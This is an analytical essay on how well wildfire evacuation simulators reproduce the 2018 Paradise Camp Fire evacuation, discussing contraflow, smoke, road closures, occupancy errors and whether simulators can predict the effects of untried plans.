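| 6 | 8:03 | 7:57 | Fire came first |
| 1, 11 and 12 | 8:03 | 8:30 to 8:31 | 27 to 28 minutes |
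| 4, 5 and 9 | 8:03 | 8:41 to 8:43 | 38 to 40 minutes |
| 10 | 8:03 | 10:30 | 2 hours 27 minutes |

The median zone had just under half an hour. Many residents had less, because the news took time to spread after the official decisions whose times the table lists. Automated phone calls reached the easternmost zones 11 minutes after the commander's request, the shortest delay of the day. In three zones, calls with the evacuation order began only after 4 p.m. Three others got no calls, and the town had no sirens.

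### The roads out

Four roads lead south out of Paradise: Pentz Road in the east, Clark Road in the middle, and Neal Road and Skyway in the west. Cross streets connect them, and Skyway also runs north to Magalia. Pentz Road was jammed at one junction by 8:15 a.m. As the fire moved west, police and firefighters directed traffic west ahead of it, first to Clark Road and then to Neal Road and Skyway. Most of the evacuation took place between 8 a.m. and 2:15 p.m.

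Maranghides and colleagues divided the road network into 114 junctions and stretches of road and rated the traffic on each every 15 minutes, from free-flowing to blocked by fire. In 17 of the 25 quarter-hours between 8:00 a.m. and 2:15 p.m., fire had closed at least two of the four exit roads. For an hour and a half around noon, it had closed three. These figures overstate the loss of capacity, because a road counts as closed if any stretch of it is. For example, fire affected the upper part of Skyway for about six hours, while the lower part carried much of the town's traffic.

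Fire also caught people in the queues. The record lists 23 burnovers, in which fire passed over people or vehicles on a road or in the open, or nearly did. Drivers left at least 235 vehicles on or beside the roads, and 58 percent of these burned. Between 1,200 and 3,300 people sheltered in 31 temporary refuge areas that first responders set up, 14 of them in parking lots. The largest, a shopping center's parking lot, held 350 to 550 vehicles.

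Officials had practiced contraflow in a 2016 drill, and they used it widely during the evacuation. Both lanes of Bille Road, a cross street, carried westbound traffic by 8:30. Drivers or police reversed lanes on Clark Road, Skyway and Neal Road over the next hour and a half. Officers at the intersection of Clark Road and Pearson Road sent southbound cars west and westbound cars south so the two streams never crossed.

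Some of the worst bottlenecks were far from the fire. Skyway ends in Chico, among traffic signals and ordinary city traffic, and by about 10 a.m. the queue stretched from there back toward Paradise. Clark Road meets another road at a four-way stop about six miles south of town. Some bottlenecks were more than nine miles away.

The record contains no counts of vehicles per hour, but it does have several speeds and queue lengths.

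| Time | Place | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40 a.m. | Merrill Road, a side street | 36 vehicles waiting to enter Pentz Road, and 44 a minute later |
| 9:00 to 9:30 a.m. | Bille Road between Pentz and Clark roads | No more than 2 miles an hour |
| 10:50 a.m. | Clark Road, south of town | Queue of 5 miles behind the four-way stop |
| 11:00 a.m. | Pearson Road, east of Clark Road | 120 vehicles in line |
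| 11:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. | Neal Road | At a standstill |
| 12:15 to 1:00 p.m. | Neal Road, toward the highway | About 10 miles an hour |

Some of these observations can be converted into flows. The queue on Clark Road began to form at about 9:45, so it took roughly 65 minutes to reach five miles. At 26 feet per car, a single lane of that length holds about 1,000 vehicles. The number of cars joining the queue therefore exceeded the number getting through the stop by up to 900 an hour. The difference was probably smaller, because cars in a slowly moving queue keep larger gaps.

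One of the few records of departures is a minute of police dashboard video from Merrill Road, during which the queue grew by eight vehicles. The road serves 158 homes, so at that rate one car from every home would have joined the queue within 20 minutes. This suggests that neighbors left almost together, but one minute of video is weak evidence about the town as a whole.

The times in the record are uncertain by more than a few minutes. Maranghides and colleagues give two sets of starting times, 5 to 15 minutes apart, for the burnovers on Pearson, Bille and Wagstaff roads. They put full contraflow on Clark Road at 9:00 in one passage and between 9:30 and 10:00 in another. They also left blank every place and time for which they had no observation. Since most of the observers were first responders, the gaps are probably largest on quiet streets and in neighborhoods that responders couldn't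 reach.

### Where the simulated cars jammed

Chen and colleagues simulated the Paradise evacuation before most of this record existed. They compared three runs that used the same 23,635 vehicles and the same assumed departure curve, which had a standard deviation of 0.7 hours.

| Routes | Traffic rules | Average time to reach an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the nearest exit | Normal | 1.77 hours |
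| Drivers reroute around jams | Normal | 0.73 hours |
| Drivers reroute around jams | Contraflow | 0.25 hours |

Chen and colleagues' contraflow plan reverses the inbound lanes of Skyway, Clark Road and Pentz Road and keeps Neal Road open in both directions for emergency vehicles. At the main junctions, it also blocks one lane of the exit road so that cars from the cross streets can merge. The plan cuts the time each car spends on the road by two-thirds, which Chen and colleagues describe as evacuating the town about three times faster. The time needed to empty the town falls by much less, because they assume that departures are spread over several hours.

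Rerouting saved the average driver 1.04 hours, and contraflow saved another 0.48 hours. Drivers in Paradise matched neither of the simulation's assumptions about route choice. Many went where police officers sent them, sometimes away from the nearest exit. The effect of the plan therefore depends on how drivers choose their routes, which the simulation does not establish.

Chen and colleagues compared the jams in the first run with the places where a newspaper had reported abandoned cars and deaths. The comparison was independent because they had not fitted the model to any traffic from the Camp Fire. The locations roughly matched, for example on the eastern part of Pearson Road, with one exception on the northern part of Skyway.

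This exception matters because the area where the simulation failed to match what happened also had the town's largest cluster of abandoned vehicles. Maranghides and colleagues found 85 of the 235 abandoned vehicles there, on a single mile of Skyway between Clark and Wagstaff roads. The simulation probably failed there because it does not include the fire. A spot fire near the road had grown into a burnover by about 8:30, and the traffic behind it had nowhere to go.

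Abandoned cars are also a poor test of a traffic model because they mark only the places where fire reached a queue. The locations of deaths are even weaker evidence, since the record ties only 7 of the 85 deaths to burnovers. Matching these locations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to place queues correctly.

The order in which the roads emptied is a better test, and the record now makes it possible. Traffic cleared first from the north and east. Wagstaff Road and upper Clark Road began to empty at about 10:30 a.m., and Bille and Elliott roads followed about an hour later. Skyway and Pearson Road were last, clearing between 1:15 and 1:45 p.m. In the first simulated run, Clark Road and upper Skyway were clear after five hours, but all of Pentz Road was still jammed.

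The simulation therefore has the last traffic jam on the wrong side of town. Simulated drivers wait for the nearest exit no matter how long the line is, while the real drivers on Pentz Road were either pushed west or trapped by the fire. Chen and colleagues published their study three years before the NIST report, so they couldn't have compared their results with it.

The baseline is also a problem, because under "normal" rules nobody uses an inbound lane, but people in Paradise were doing so from 8:30. The difference between 0.73 and 0.25 hours is therefore the benefit of full contraflow over none, and the real evacuation was somewhere in between. The plan uses Neal Road for emergency vehicles. On the day, police discussed keeping it open in both directions, but at about 9:45 they decided that the evacuation was more urgent and reversed the inbound lane. Fire crews driving in against the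 traffic later averaged 2 miles an hour.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledged that they excluded congestion outside the town. Their model counts a car as evacuated once it reaches an exit road, but a driver could leave Paradise on Clark Road and join a five-mile queue that was at one point within half a mile of the advancing fire. If the four-way stop had let through no more vehicles than it did that day, a second outbound lane would have held more cars without getting them away any sooner. The simulated benefit of contraflow is therefore best read as an upper limit, which Paradise could have reached only if the roads beyond it had carried cars away as fast as they arrived.

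Chen and colleagues simulated one kind of fire damage by closing Pentz Road at different times in runs with contraflow and rerouting. The average time to reach an exit rose from 0.25 hours to between 0.28 and 0.46 hours, with the largest increase when the road closed at the peak of departures. They concluded that losing one of four exits has a limited effect. They did not simulate closures on two or more exits, although fire had closed parts of at least two during most of the real evacuation.

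The inputs were also uncertain. The vehicle total averages 2.2 for each of Paradise's 10,700 households, while households in the 2024 Roxborough Park drill took an average of 1.4. At that rate, about 15,000 vehicles would have left. However, the total excludes traffic from Magalia, whose residents normally reach Chico through Paradise.

The departure curve was based on news reports that put the first order for Paradise at 8:03 and the order for the whole town at 9:17, over an hour later than in the NIST record. It also assumed that a car's departure time doesn't depend on where it starts. Orders and fire moved through the town from east to west, so this assumption spreads early departures across the town when they were concentrated in the east. Chen and colleagues noted that the assumption would need refining for a town where the warning reaches some areas first.

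### Warnings and behavior

Two other models of the Camp Fire pay more attention to how people hear about a fire and respond to it. One is the University of California's spatial-queue study. Its queues can in principle reproduce the blocked side streets that Maranghides and colleagues describe, and a modeler could test its simulation of warning messages separately. The record shows that the command center and the incident commander worked from different lists of evacuated zones for at least 46 minutes. The first phone calls went out 11 minutes after the commander's request for the easternmost zones, but 31 minutes after the request for the next ones.

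The other is an agent-based model. *Fast-moving dire wildfire evacuation simulation* reports that its developers surveyed evacuees after the disaster and used decision trees to turn the answers into rules for simulated residents. A decision tree splits people by one characteristic after another, such as whether they own a smartphone, until each group has its own predicted behavior. The developers then simulated worse conditions. Travel times were longer when fewer people used smartphones, when people learned of the fire later, and when fewer vehicles were available. In the last two cases, more people were also trapped.

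These results compare one simulated scenario with another. The directions of the effects are plausible, and the finding on late awareness fits what happened in Paradise, where many residents had less than half an hour. Their size depends on whether the simulated roads jam as the real ones did, which a survey can't show. Having fewer vehicles also lengthened travel in this model, whereas limiting each household to one car shortened the evacuation in Zhao and Wong's model of Berkeley. Both results are possible because fewer cars shorten queues but leave some people without a ride.

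The survey is useful for validation because it supplies departure behavior without using any traffic data, and the traffic record comes from first responders who weren't asked about departures. A modeler could therefore set departures from the survey and test the simulated traffic against the NIST record, with almost no overlap between the two sources. The survey probably underrepresents people who heard too late or couldn't leave, which is its main weakness.

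### Sixteen percent against twenty

Of these models, only WiSE 2.0 has a published figure for how closely it matched the Camp Fire. Chalgham and colleagues simulated the fire from its recorded starting point and wind, drew each vehicle's delay from a regression on the community's demographics, and ran the traffic in SUMO. They assumed a warning one hour before the fire entered Paradise. The model gave a 16 percent probability of safe evacuation, which they describe as close to responders' estimate that 20 percent of residents had left when the fire arrived.

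Chalgham and colleagues used the Camp Fire both to calibrate the platform and to validate it, so the comparison was not an independent test. They don't report which parameters they adjusted. A platform user can set the warning time, the share of people the warning fails to reach, and the number of people per vehicle, and many combinations of these settings could produce a figure near 20 percent. They also give no source for the responders' estimate, which is a rough guess by people who were busy responding to the fire.

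Whether the one-hour warning matches the NIST timeline depends on what counts as a warning and what counts as the fire's arrival.

| Start of the warning period | Time until the first fire report in town (7:49) | Time until the main front arrived (about 8:30) |
|---|---|---|
| First evacuation warning for any zone (7:32) | 17 minutes | 58 minutes |
| First evacuation order for any zone (7:46) | 3 minutes | 44 minutes |
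| Order for the whole town (8:03) | None: the order came 14 minutes later | 27 minutes |

Only one of the six combinations comes close to an hour. It counts from a warning that covered just the town's eastern edge, and it ignores the spot fires already burning in town. Chalgham and colleagues say the one-hour assumption agrees with NIST's timeline and present it as a late warning, but it gives most residents more time than they had.

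With a warning shorter than one hour, the model would no longer match the 20 percent that responders saw gone. With four hours, the model's evacuation probability rises above 88 percent, and with 6.5 hours almost everyone gets out. These figures look like points on a curve of the share of vehicles that are out after a given time. If so, the share after half an hour must be below the one-hour figure of 16 percent, and it is probably below 8 percent because such curves start slowly.

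With 6.5 hours of warning, nearly everyone leaves the simulated town before the fire arrives. The real evacuation took about that long even with fire on the roads and queues from Chico, so one with open roads should be faster. The simulated residents may take too long to set off, or the simulated roads may carry too little traffic, and a single percentage isn't enough to tell which.

The meaning of "safe" is also unclear. About 40,000 people evacuated and 85 died, so roughly 99.8 percent survived, far more than the 16 percent counted as safe. The platform requires a vehicle to stay ahead of the fire along its whole route, so a driver who waits three hours in a parking lot while firefighters hold back the flames, then leaves in a convoy, counts the same as one who dies in a burning car. At noon, an escort led about 50 vehicles from the burnover on Bille Road along Wagstaff Road to a refuge.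 All of them would count as unsafe because they drove through an area the fire had already reached.

This strict definition is reasonable for planning, since no planner should rely on people surviving a burnover. But it makes the comparison with the responders' estimate doubtful, because they estimated how many people had left when the fire arrived. Many others left later and still stayed ahead of the fire, because it didn't reach zone 10 in the west until 10:30. The share of safe vehicles should therefore be higher than the share that had left when the fire arrived, perhaps much higher. If the platform's 16 percent is the share of safe vehicles, it is probably far too low. If it is the share that had left, it doesn't test the platform's distinctive stretch-by-stretch calculation.

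Chalgham and colleagues found with the platform that closing Honey Run Road, a steep canyon road, raised the probability of safe evacuation by about 1.5 percentage points, because drivers took Skyway instead. Of the seven deaths that Maranghides and colleagues link to burnovers in the real fire, five were on Edgewood Lane, one on Pearson Road and one in Concow. None were on Honey Run Road, which Chalgham and colleagues call the deadliest way out. Skyway had two burnovers and the largest cluster of abandoned cars. The 1.5-point gain is also less than half the 4-point gap between the model and the responders' estimate.

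### What a demanding hindcast would have to reproduce

A hindcast of the Paradise evacuation simulates the event and compares the result with what was recorded. The total duration, a little over six hours, would be the easiest target but a weak one, since many different departure curves could match it. The NIST record supports harder tests, provided the modeler first decides which parts of it to use as inputs and which to compare with the simulation's output.

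A sensible first stage would give the simulator the recorded road closures, contraflow times and evacuation orders, and have it predict the traffic. Errors would then come from the departures, the routes or the road model, not from a bad fire forecast. In the second stage, the simulator would get only the ignition point, the weather and the orders, and would also have to predict which roads the fire closes and when. Planners preparing for a future fire don't know the closures, so only the second stage resembles how they would use the simulator.

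The departures would come from the survey of evacuees or from phone location data. If neither is available, the modeler could fit the departures to the traffic before 10 a.m. and predict the traffic for the rest of the day. By 10 a.m. the main exits were full, fire was closing Clark Road south of town, and police were sending cars from one exit road to another. A model that had learned only the morning's pattern would be unlikely to predict the afternoon's traffic correctly.

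The main test would be the traffic ratings. There are 2,850 combinations of the 114 places and 25 quarter-hours, and the roughly 1,100 traffic observations cover fewer than half of them, unless many observations describe several at once. The modeler should score the simulator only on combinations that have data, and compare its score with that of a rule that needs no simulator. For example, if 65 percent of the rated combinations show heavy traffic, a rule that always predicts heavy traffic would be right 65 percent of the time, so a simulator that scored 70 percent would add little.

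Several specific results would be harder to get right by chance:

- The roads empty from the north and east, and Skyway and Pearson Road are the last to clear.
- The queue on Clark Road starts at a junction six miles outside town at about 9:45 and is five miles long an hour later. This requires a map that extends well beyond Paradise, with Chico's ordinary traffic on it.
- Traffic on Bille Road moves at 2 miles an hour or less between 9:00 and 9:30.
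- Fire cuts off somewhere between 1,200 and 3,300 people, most of them in the east and north of the town and along Clark Road, and the largest group of stranded cars is on upper Skyway.

Simulated times should count as correct if they fall within about 15 minutes of the recorded times, since the record is only about that precise. A single run isn't enough, because a spot fire that lands a few hundred yards away can close a different road. The modeler should run the simulator many times with different embers, departures and driver behavior, and report how often the runs reproduce each recorded result. If the five-mile queue forms in 60 runs out of 100, the real evacuation is a typical outcome of the model, but if it forms in only 2, the model has probably missed something about Clark Road.

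The record also includes policy changes made during the evacuation, which a hindcast could use directly. Police reversed Neal Road's inbound lane at about 9:45, and by 11:15 the road was full for some seven miles, from the highway back to the town limits. A simulator given only the time of the reversal should fill the road at about the same pace. If it shows traffic flowing freely at 11:15, it would exaggerate the value of any plan that sends more cars down Neal Road.

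## Fidelity gaps: what the simulators leave out

A fidelity gap is a difference between a simulator and reality that changes the simulator's output. Most simulators leave out much of what delayed drivers in Paradise, including the fire on the exit roads and the four-way stop six miles outside town. Some gaps make simulated evacuations faster than real ones, and others make them slower. A few barely affect the clearance time but change who is still in town when the fire arrives.

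### Driving in smoke

Researchers can't ask volunteers to drive past a wildfire, so they study driving in smoke with virtual reality. *WUI-NITY 4* (Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Lund University in Sweden in which 37 people drove along a simulated two-lane highway after a researcher told them that a forest fire had forced them to evacuate. Each person drove through five levels of smoke in random order, first alone and then behind six cars that slowed down in steps. The analysis covers the 30 people who had no technical trouble, did not stop because of sickness and kept control of the car.

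Alone on the road, these drivers averaged 84 kilometers an hour in clear air, 61 in the thinnest smoke and 47 in the thickest, in which a person could read a speed-limit sign from only about 20 meters. Ronchi and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

r = 1 − 0.497 e^(−0.0291/K)

Here r is the share of their clear-air speed that drivers keep, and K is the extinction coefficient, which measures how much light the smoke blocks per meter. By this formula, the thinnest smoke (K = 0.05) cuts clear-air speed by 28 percent, and smoke four times as dense cuts it by 43 percent. Lundkvist and Larsson (2026), in *Driving behaviour in smoke*, also found that drivers slowed as visibility fell when they tested 89 people in the same set-up.

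Smoke did not consistently change how closely drivers followed other cars. Eleven of the 30 drivers said they drove closer when they could see less, mostly to keep the car ahead in sight, and six said they stayed farther back. Ronchi and colleagues therefore propose that smoke slows drivers only when traffic isn't already slowing them.

This assumption largely determines how much capacity a smoky road loses. With the fitted following distances, each car takes up 8.8 meters when stationary, plus the distance it covers in about 2.5 seconds when moving. A lane then carries about 1,260 cars an hour at 84 kilometers an hour and 1,140 at 47, a loss of 9 percent. In the 2022 smoke model from Intini and colleagues, capacity falls from 1,300 to about 400 vehicles an hour in the densest smoke, a loss of 69 percent. If smoke that thick lay over the invented town's exit throughout the evacuation, the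 clearance time would rise from 6 hours to about 6 hours 40 minutes under the first estimate and to more than 19 hours under the second.

The smaller loss has better support, because the larger one depends on an assumed link between speed and capacity. Intini and colleagues took that link partly from studies of rain and snow, which lower free speeds by only 3 to 12 percent, and applied it to a 69 percent drop in free speed.

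But 9 percent may be too low. Only eight of the 30 drivers in the Lund experiment felt the evacuation was urgent, and several had expected to see flames. *Driving behaviour during wildfire evacuation* (Rohaert, 2025) reports that drivers evacuating on real California freeways left larger gaps than usual. Some Lund participants also wondered aloud whether they would drive at all in such poor visibility, and the formula doesn't cover a driver who stops in the only lane.

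On a road with little traffic, smoke lengthens the drive. When Intini and colleagues simulated the 2019 Roxborough Park drill with 272 people, the evacuation took about two hours in the densest smoke instead of one hour and fifty minutes, an increase of 9 percent. This result doesn't transfer to a town with queues, because the drill's roads never reached capacity.

Smoke probably makes crashes more likely too. At 47 kilometers an hour, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at SUMO's default rate needs about 32 meters to stop, which is farther than the 20 meters at which a sign became readable. A stationary car is easier to see than the number on a sign, but the driver still has little extra distance in which to stop. Intini and colleagues cite crashes during large wildfire evacuations in Australia and Europe, and note that researchers have not yet studied how to prevent them.

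### Roads and junctions that fail

Many simulations keep the same road network from start to finish. At Fort McMurray and in Paradise, fire closed exit roads while people still needed them, and a fallen tree or power line can close a road that the flames never reach. Leaving out closures makes clearance times look too short. It also makes every route look equally dependable, so an algorithm trained to give route advice could fill a wooded canyon road to capacity.

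When Ronchi and colleagues built SUMO into WUI-NITY, they modified its code so that the platform could edit the road network during a run. The modeler still needs a time for each closure, which depends on a fire forecast that may be off by 40 percent.

Abandoned cars are harder to model because congestion helps cause them. INRIX's *Learning from the Palisades Fire* reports that traffic exceeded road capacity, that some people left their cars and fled on foot, and that the congestion also hindered emergency crews. Each abandoned car narrows the road for the drivers behind it, who may then have to abandon theirs. A simulator without this feedback may be accurate when an evacuation goes smoothly but much too optimistic when it doesn't. It would also favor plans that keep a single road full, although one stalled car there could trap thousands of people.

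Simulators can overestimate or underestimate delays at intersections. Intini and colleagues used a traffic model that omits these delays, arguing that most queuing in a large evacuation happens along the road and that officials may run intersections differently, for example by turning signals off. In Paradise, however, a five-mile queue formed behind a four-way stop.

The invented town's exit could be a junction with a traffic signal that gives the main road enough green time for 1,500 cars an hour. In a power cut, a policy that learned to time the signals would be useless, and drivers would treat the dark signal as a four-way stop. If one car then enters the junction every four seconds, and half of them come from the cross street, only 450 cars an hour get out of town and clearing it takes 20 hours. A police officer who holds back the cross street could let through more than 1,500 cars an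 hour. A simulator with working signals would therefore overestimate the flow at a four-way stop and underestimate it under police control.

### Who leaves, and in how many cars

The usual departure models leave out trips to fetch children or relatives, which matter most when there is little notice. Leaving them out may make little difference in a long evacuation, according to the 2019 review by Intini and colleagues.

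Suppose that 900 parents in the invented town work elsewhere and drive in to fetch their children, then drive out again. The extra 900 vehicles at the exit add 36 minutes to the clearance time. A simulation where everyone starts at home leaves out these trips, and the error matters most for contraflow. Reversing the inbound lane has no downside in that simulation because nobody needs it, but in the town it would keep the parents out while their children waited.

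A simulator's vehicle count can be wrong by a factor of two or more. *A data-driven approach to improving evacuation time estimates during wildfires* (Li, 2022) studied Tahoe Donner, a neighborhood of Truckee, California, with only two ways out. Second homes occupy 70.5 percent of its 5,859 residential parcels. In 2019 and 2020, police counted the cars at 395 homes early in the morning on weekends and holidays. Between 37.5 and 58.3 percent of the homes were occupied, with the peak on July 4, 2020. The average was 2.4 to 2.7 vehicles per home.

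If those averages refer to occupied homes, Tahoe Donner held between about 5,000 and 8,800 vehicles. Li notes that earlier studies usually assumed every home was occupied, which would give 13,400 to 15,000. An agency that used the higher figures would greatly overestimate the time it needed, and might order evacuations too early or tell people to shelter when they still had time to leave. The true range is probably wider than the range in the counts, since the police didn't count on ordinary weekdays and local officials chose which homes to count.

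The average of 1.4 cars in the Roxborough Park drill suggests that people don't necessarily take every car they own. Some also tow trailers. If one vehicle in ten has a trailer and takes up 50 feet of road instead of 26, the queue is 9 percent longer.

In the census data that Li used, 2.2 percent of households had no vehicle. A simulator that models only private cars leaves out these households, which hardly affects the clearance time. But their members are among the most likely to be left behind, and such a simulator would show no benefit from spending on buses.

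Many people stay despite an order. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* found that when orders came late or at night in the Palisades and Eaton fires, fewer people complied and those who left took longer. It also flagged map squares where the average percentage damage to buildings was higher than the percentage of Facebook users who had left. The flagged communities were more socially vulnerable and had a higher fire risk. This comparison shows where to look for people who stayed, but it can't show how many did, because building damage and departures are different quantities.

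A simulation in which everyone obeys the evacuation order puts too many cars on the road, so it overestimates clearance time. It also leaves nobody at home, so refuge sites and door-to-door searches look less useful than they are.

Other people leave without an order. Suppose officials order the invented town's three zones to evacuate an hour apart, starting with the one nearest the fire. If everyone waits their turn, the last car from the nearest zone gets out after 2 hours. If 40 percent of the drivers in the other two zones leave during the first hour anyway, 5,400 vehicles set off in that hour, and the last car from the nearest zone gets out after 3 hours 36 minutes. The whole town takes 6 hours to clear in both cases, so the clearance time does not show that staggering the zones has mostly failed.

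Drivers may also ignore the routes that officials assign. *Effects of Data Resolution and Human Behavior on Large Scale Evacuation Simulations* (Lu, 2013) cites an earlier simulation involving a nuclear plant, in which having all drivers follow their assigned routes made no significant difference compared with having none follow them. This is reassuring about non-compliance, but it also implies that the assigned routes were no better than the ones drivers chose.

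Warnings that never arrive have a similar effect to a late order for the households that miss them. Three zones of Paradise got no automated calls. A simulator that starts every household's delay at the moment of the order tends to underestimate clearance time. It also overstates the value of an earlier order, which directly helps only the people who hear about it.

### Ordinary traffic and the edge of the map

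Evacuees share the road with other traffic, as Rohaert and colleagues found on the freeway near the Glass Fire. In the invented town, two hours of rush-hour traffic at 500 vehicles an hour would add 40 minutes to the clearance time if it all used the same exit as the evacuees. A simulator without commuters would omit this delay, and a policy trained in it would not learn to avoid issuing an order at 5 p.m.

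Simulators also usually remove cars that reach the edge of the map, so they leave out any queue that backs up from beyond it. Suppose a town's exit road runs six miles to a junction that passes only 1,000 vehicles an hour, and the road holds 1,200 stationary cars. If 1,500 cars an hour leave town, the road fills up in 2 hours 24 minutes. After that, cars can leave town only as fast as the junction lets them through. Contraflow doubles the exit's capacity and gives waiting cars a second lane, but it doesn't increase the junction's capacity.

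| | Town clears, if the map ends at the exit | Town clears, if the map includes the junction | Last car passes the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane out | 6 hours | 7 hours 48 minutes | 9 hours |
| Contraflow | 3 hours | 6 hours 36 minutes | 9 hours |

Contraflow saves 3 hours on the smaller map and 1 hour 12 minutes on the larger one. If the fire also threatens the six miles of road, drivers aren't safe until they pass the junction, and contraflow saves no time.

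The Facebook study found that most evacuation trips ended in residential areas, while longer trips ended more often at hotels and public facilities. A simulator that sends everyone to official shelters could therefore put traffic on the wrong roads beyond the town.

The table lists the usual direction of each error. "Too fast" means the simulated clearance time is shorter than the real one would be.

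| What the simulator leaves out | Simulated clearance | Policies it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Too fast | Time of the order, route advice |
| Road closures | Too fast | Route advice, contraflow |
| Crashes and abandoned cars | Too fast, especially in heavy jams | Plans that rely on one road |
| Power cuts at junctions | Too fast | Signal timing |
| Police directing traffic | Too slow | Signal timing, where to post officers |
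| Trips to fetch children or relatives | Usually too fast | Contraflow, time of the order |
| Empty second homes | Too slow | Time of the order, choice between leaving and sheltering |
| Visitors, extra cars and trailers | Too fast | Zone order, limits on cars per household |
| People who leave without an order | Little changed if they live in town, too fast if they come from elsewhere | Zone order |
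| People who stay | Too slow | Refuge sites, searches |
| Households without a car | Little changed | Buses |
| Warnings that never arrive | Usually too fast | Time of the order |
| Ordinary traffic | Too fast | Time of the order, roadblocks |
| Jams beyond the map | Too fast | Contraflow |

### Two errors that cancel

Some gaps lengthen the simulated clearance time and others shorten it, so a model can get the total right by accident. Suppose a modeler uses census data to assign 3,000 vehicles to each of the invented town's three zones. The fire comes on a holiday weekend. The zone nearest the fire is full of vacation cabins, and visitors have raised its count to 4,800 vehicles. Many residents of the farthest zone are away, leaving 1,200 there. Officials order the zones to evacuate an hour apart, nearest first.

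| | Model | Holiday weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the zone nearest the fire | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| Vehicles in the middle zone | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Vehicles in the farthest zone | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Clearance time for the town | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Last car from the nearest zone passes the exit | 2 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes |

Leaving out only the visitors would have made the simulated clearance time 1 hour 12 minutes too short, and leaving out only the absences would have made it too long by the same amount. The two errors cancel, so a modeler who compared only clearance times would find neither. But if the fire reaches the nearest zone after two and a half hours, everyone from that zone is safely out in the model, while in reality 1,050 of its vehicles are still waiting to get through the exit. A policy trained in this model could learn that a two-hour head start is enough for the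 people in most danger, when they need more than three hours.

### More detail needs more data

Adding a realistic feature can make a model less accurate if it corrects only one of two errors that offset each other. If the modeler accounted for the residents who were away but not for the visitors, the predicted clearance time would fall from a correct 6 hours to 4 hours 48 minutes.

Each feature also adds parameters that someone has to measure. The smoke formula has two. Fitted to data from 30 people, it predicts that drivers in the densest smoke keep 57 percent of their speed. When Ronchi and colleagues fitted the same formula to an earlier experiment, the figure was about 32 percent. To use either version, a modeler also needs the smoke density at drivers' eye level on every road as the fire moves. Intini and colleagues note that reliable data of this kind from real wildfires are lacking.

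If a clearance time is the product of four quantities with independent errors of about 20 percent each, it is uncertain by about 40 percent. Leaving a quantity out doesn't remove its uncertainty. A model with no occupancy rate effectively assumes 100 percent occupancy, which for Tahoe Donner is further from the truth than any rate the police recorded.

Lu simulated evacuations of Alexandria, Virginia, with people grouped into large planning zones and again with squares 90 meters across, and concluded that large zones make an evacuation look worse than it would be. This is plausible because a conventional model sends all of a zone's traffic to one point on the road network, which can create a jam that real drivers, starting from many streets, would not encounter. But Lu compared the simulations with each other and not with a recorded evacuation, so it is uncertain how much finer maps improve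 accuracy.

People collected the Tahoe Donner counts over two summers to estimate two numbers for one neighborhood, and the counts improved the model. Where no one has done this, a modeler can run the simulator at both ends of the plausible range for the unmeasured value. If one plan beats another whether smoke cuts capacity by 9 percent or 69 percent, the choice between them doesn't depend on the missing measurement. If the better plan changes, someone has to measure how closely drivers follow one another in real smoke before more detailed traffic modeling can settle the choice.

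## Counterfactual validity: predicting the effect of an untried policy

A simulator has counterfactual validity if it is correct about what would have happened under a policy that was not used. Nobody can observe that outcome, because a town evacuates under one policy at a time. Let T(P) be the real clearance time under policy P, and M(P) the simulated one. A hindcast of an evacuation under policy P₀ only compares M(P₀) with T(P₀), so it doesn't test counterfactual validity. A planner considering a switch to P₁ needs the simulated change, M(P₁) − M(P₀), to match the real one, T(P₁) − T(P₀), and nobody has observed T(P₁).

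### From a good match to a new plan

A short and tempting argument seems to close this gap:

1. The simulator reproduced a real evacuation.
2. A simulator that reproduces a real evacuation has the causes right.
3. A simulator that has the causes right also predicts correctly under a different policy.

If all three statements hold, planners can believe the prediction for an untried policy. Chalgham and colleagues make a similar argument for WiSE 2.0. They conclude that the platform "reproduces responders' first-hand observations" of the Camp Fire and quantifies the benefit of changes to warnings and roads.

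Whether the first statement is true depends on how much of the evacuation the simulator reproduced. WiSE 2.0 matched one percentage, which is very little. A much harder test is to predict when dozens of streets jammed without fitting the simulator to those streets. A simulator that passed this test would have reproduced the evacuation in a useful sense, but the argument can still fail even when the first statement is true.

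Several departure curves can fit the same exit count, so matching that count seems to be weak evidence that a simulator can predict the effect of an untried plan. But a traffic simulator also includes constraints that hold under any plan, such as that two cars can't occupy the same space and that a lane passes only so many cars an hour. A good match adds support to mechanisms that people already had reason to believe, so a simulator deserves more trust about an untried plan than a formula fitted to past clearance times. Even with every mechanism right, though, it can have the wrong capacity for a stretch of road that the recorded evacuation never filled.

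### Two roads and a merge

Suppose the invented town has two roads out. Road A can carry 1,500 vehicles an hour, or 3,000 with contraflow, and road B can carry 1,000. The 9,000 vehicles set off evenly over three hours, as before, and the fire threatens both roads for more than 15 kilometers. Driving time is short enough to ignore.

Plan C reverses the inbound lane of road A and reserves road B for fire engines. Plan S reverses no lanes and sends 5,400 vehicles down A and 3,600 down B. In the simulator, plan C clears the town's 9,000 vehicles in 3 hours, at 3,000 per hour, and plan S clears them in 3.6 hours, at 2,500 per hour, so C looks better.

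Now suppose the reversed lane ends 15 kilometers down road A, where all the traffic has to merge, and only 2,000 vehicles an hour can get through the merge. Plan C then takes 4.5 hours. Plan S still takes 3.6 hours, because it never sends more than 1,500 vehicles an hour to the merge.

| Capacity of the merge (vehicles an hour) | Plan C | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 or more | 3 hours | 3.6 hours |
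| 2,500 | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 2,000 | 4.5 hours | 3.6 hours |

Suppose also that the town has evacuated once before, without contraflow. A simulator with a merge capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour and one with a capacity of 5,000 would reproduce that evacuation equally well, so even GPS traces from all 9,000 vehicles couldn't show which is more accurate. The record shows only that the merge can handle at least 1,500 vehicles an hour, but the choice between the plans depends on whether it can handle 2,500.

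Even a trial of plan C could mislead officials who counted cars at the edge of town. By hour 3, 3,000 vehicles would be waiting at the merge. At 26 feet each in two lanes, they would form a queue about 12 kilometers long, which would end short of the town. Moving cars need more room, so the queue might be long enough to reach the town. If it didn't, the count would match the predicted three hours despite the queue.

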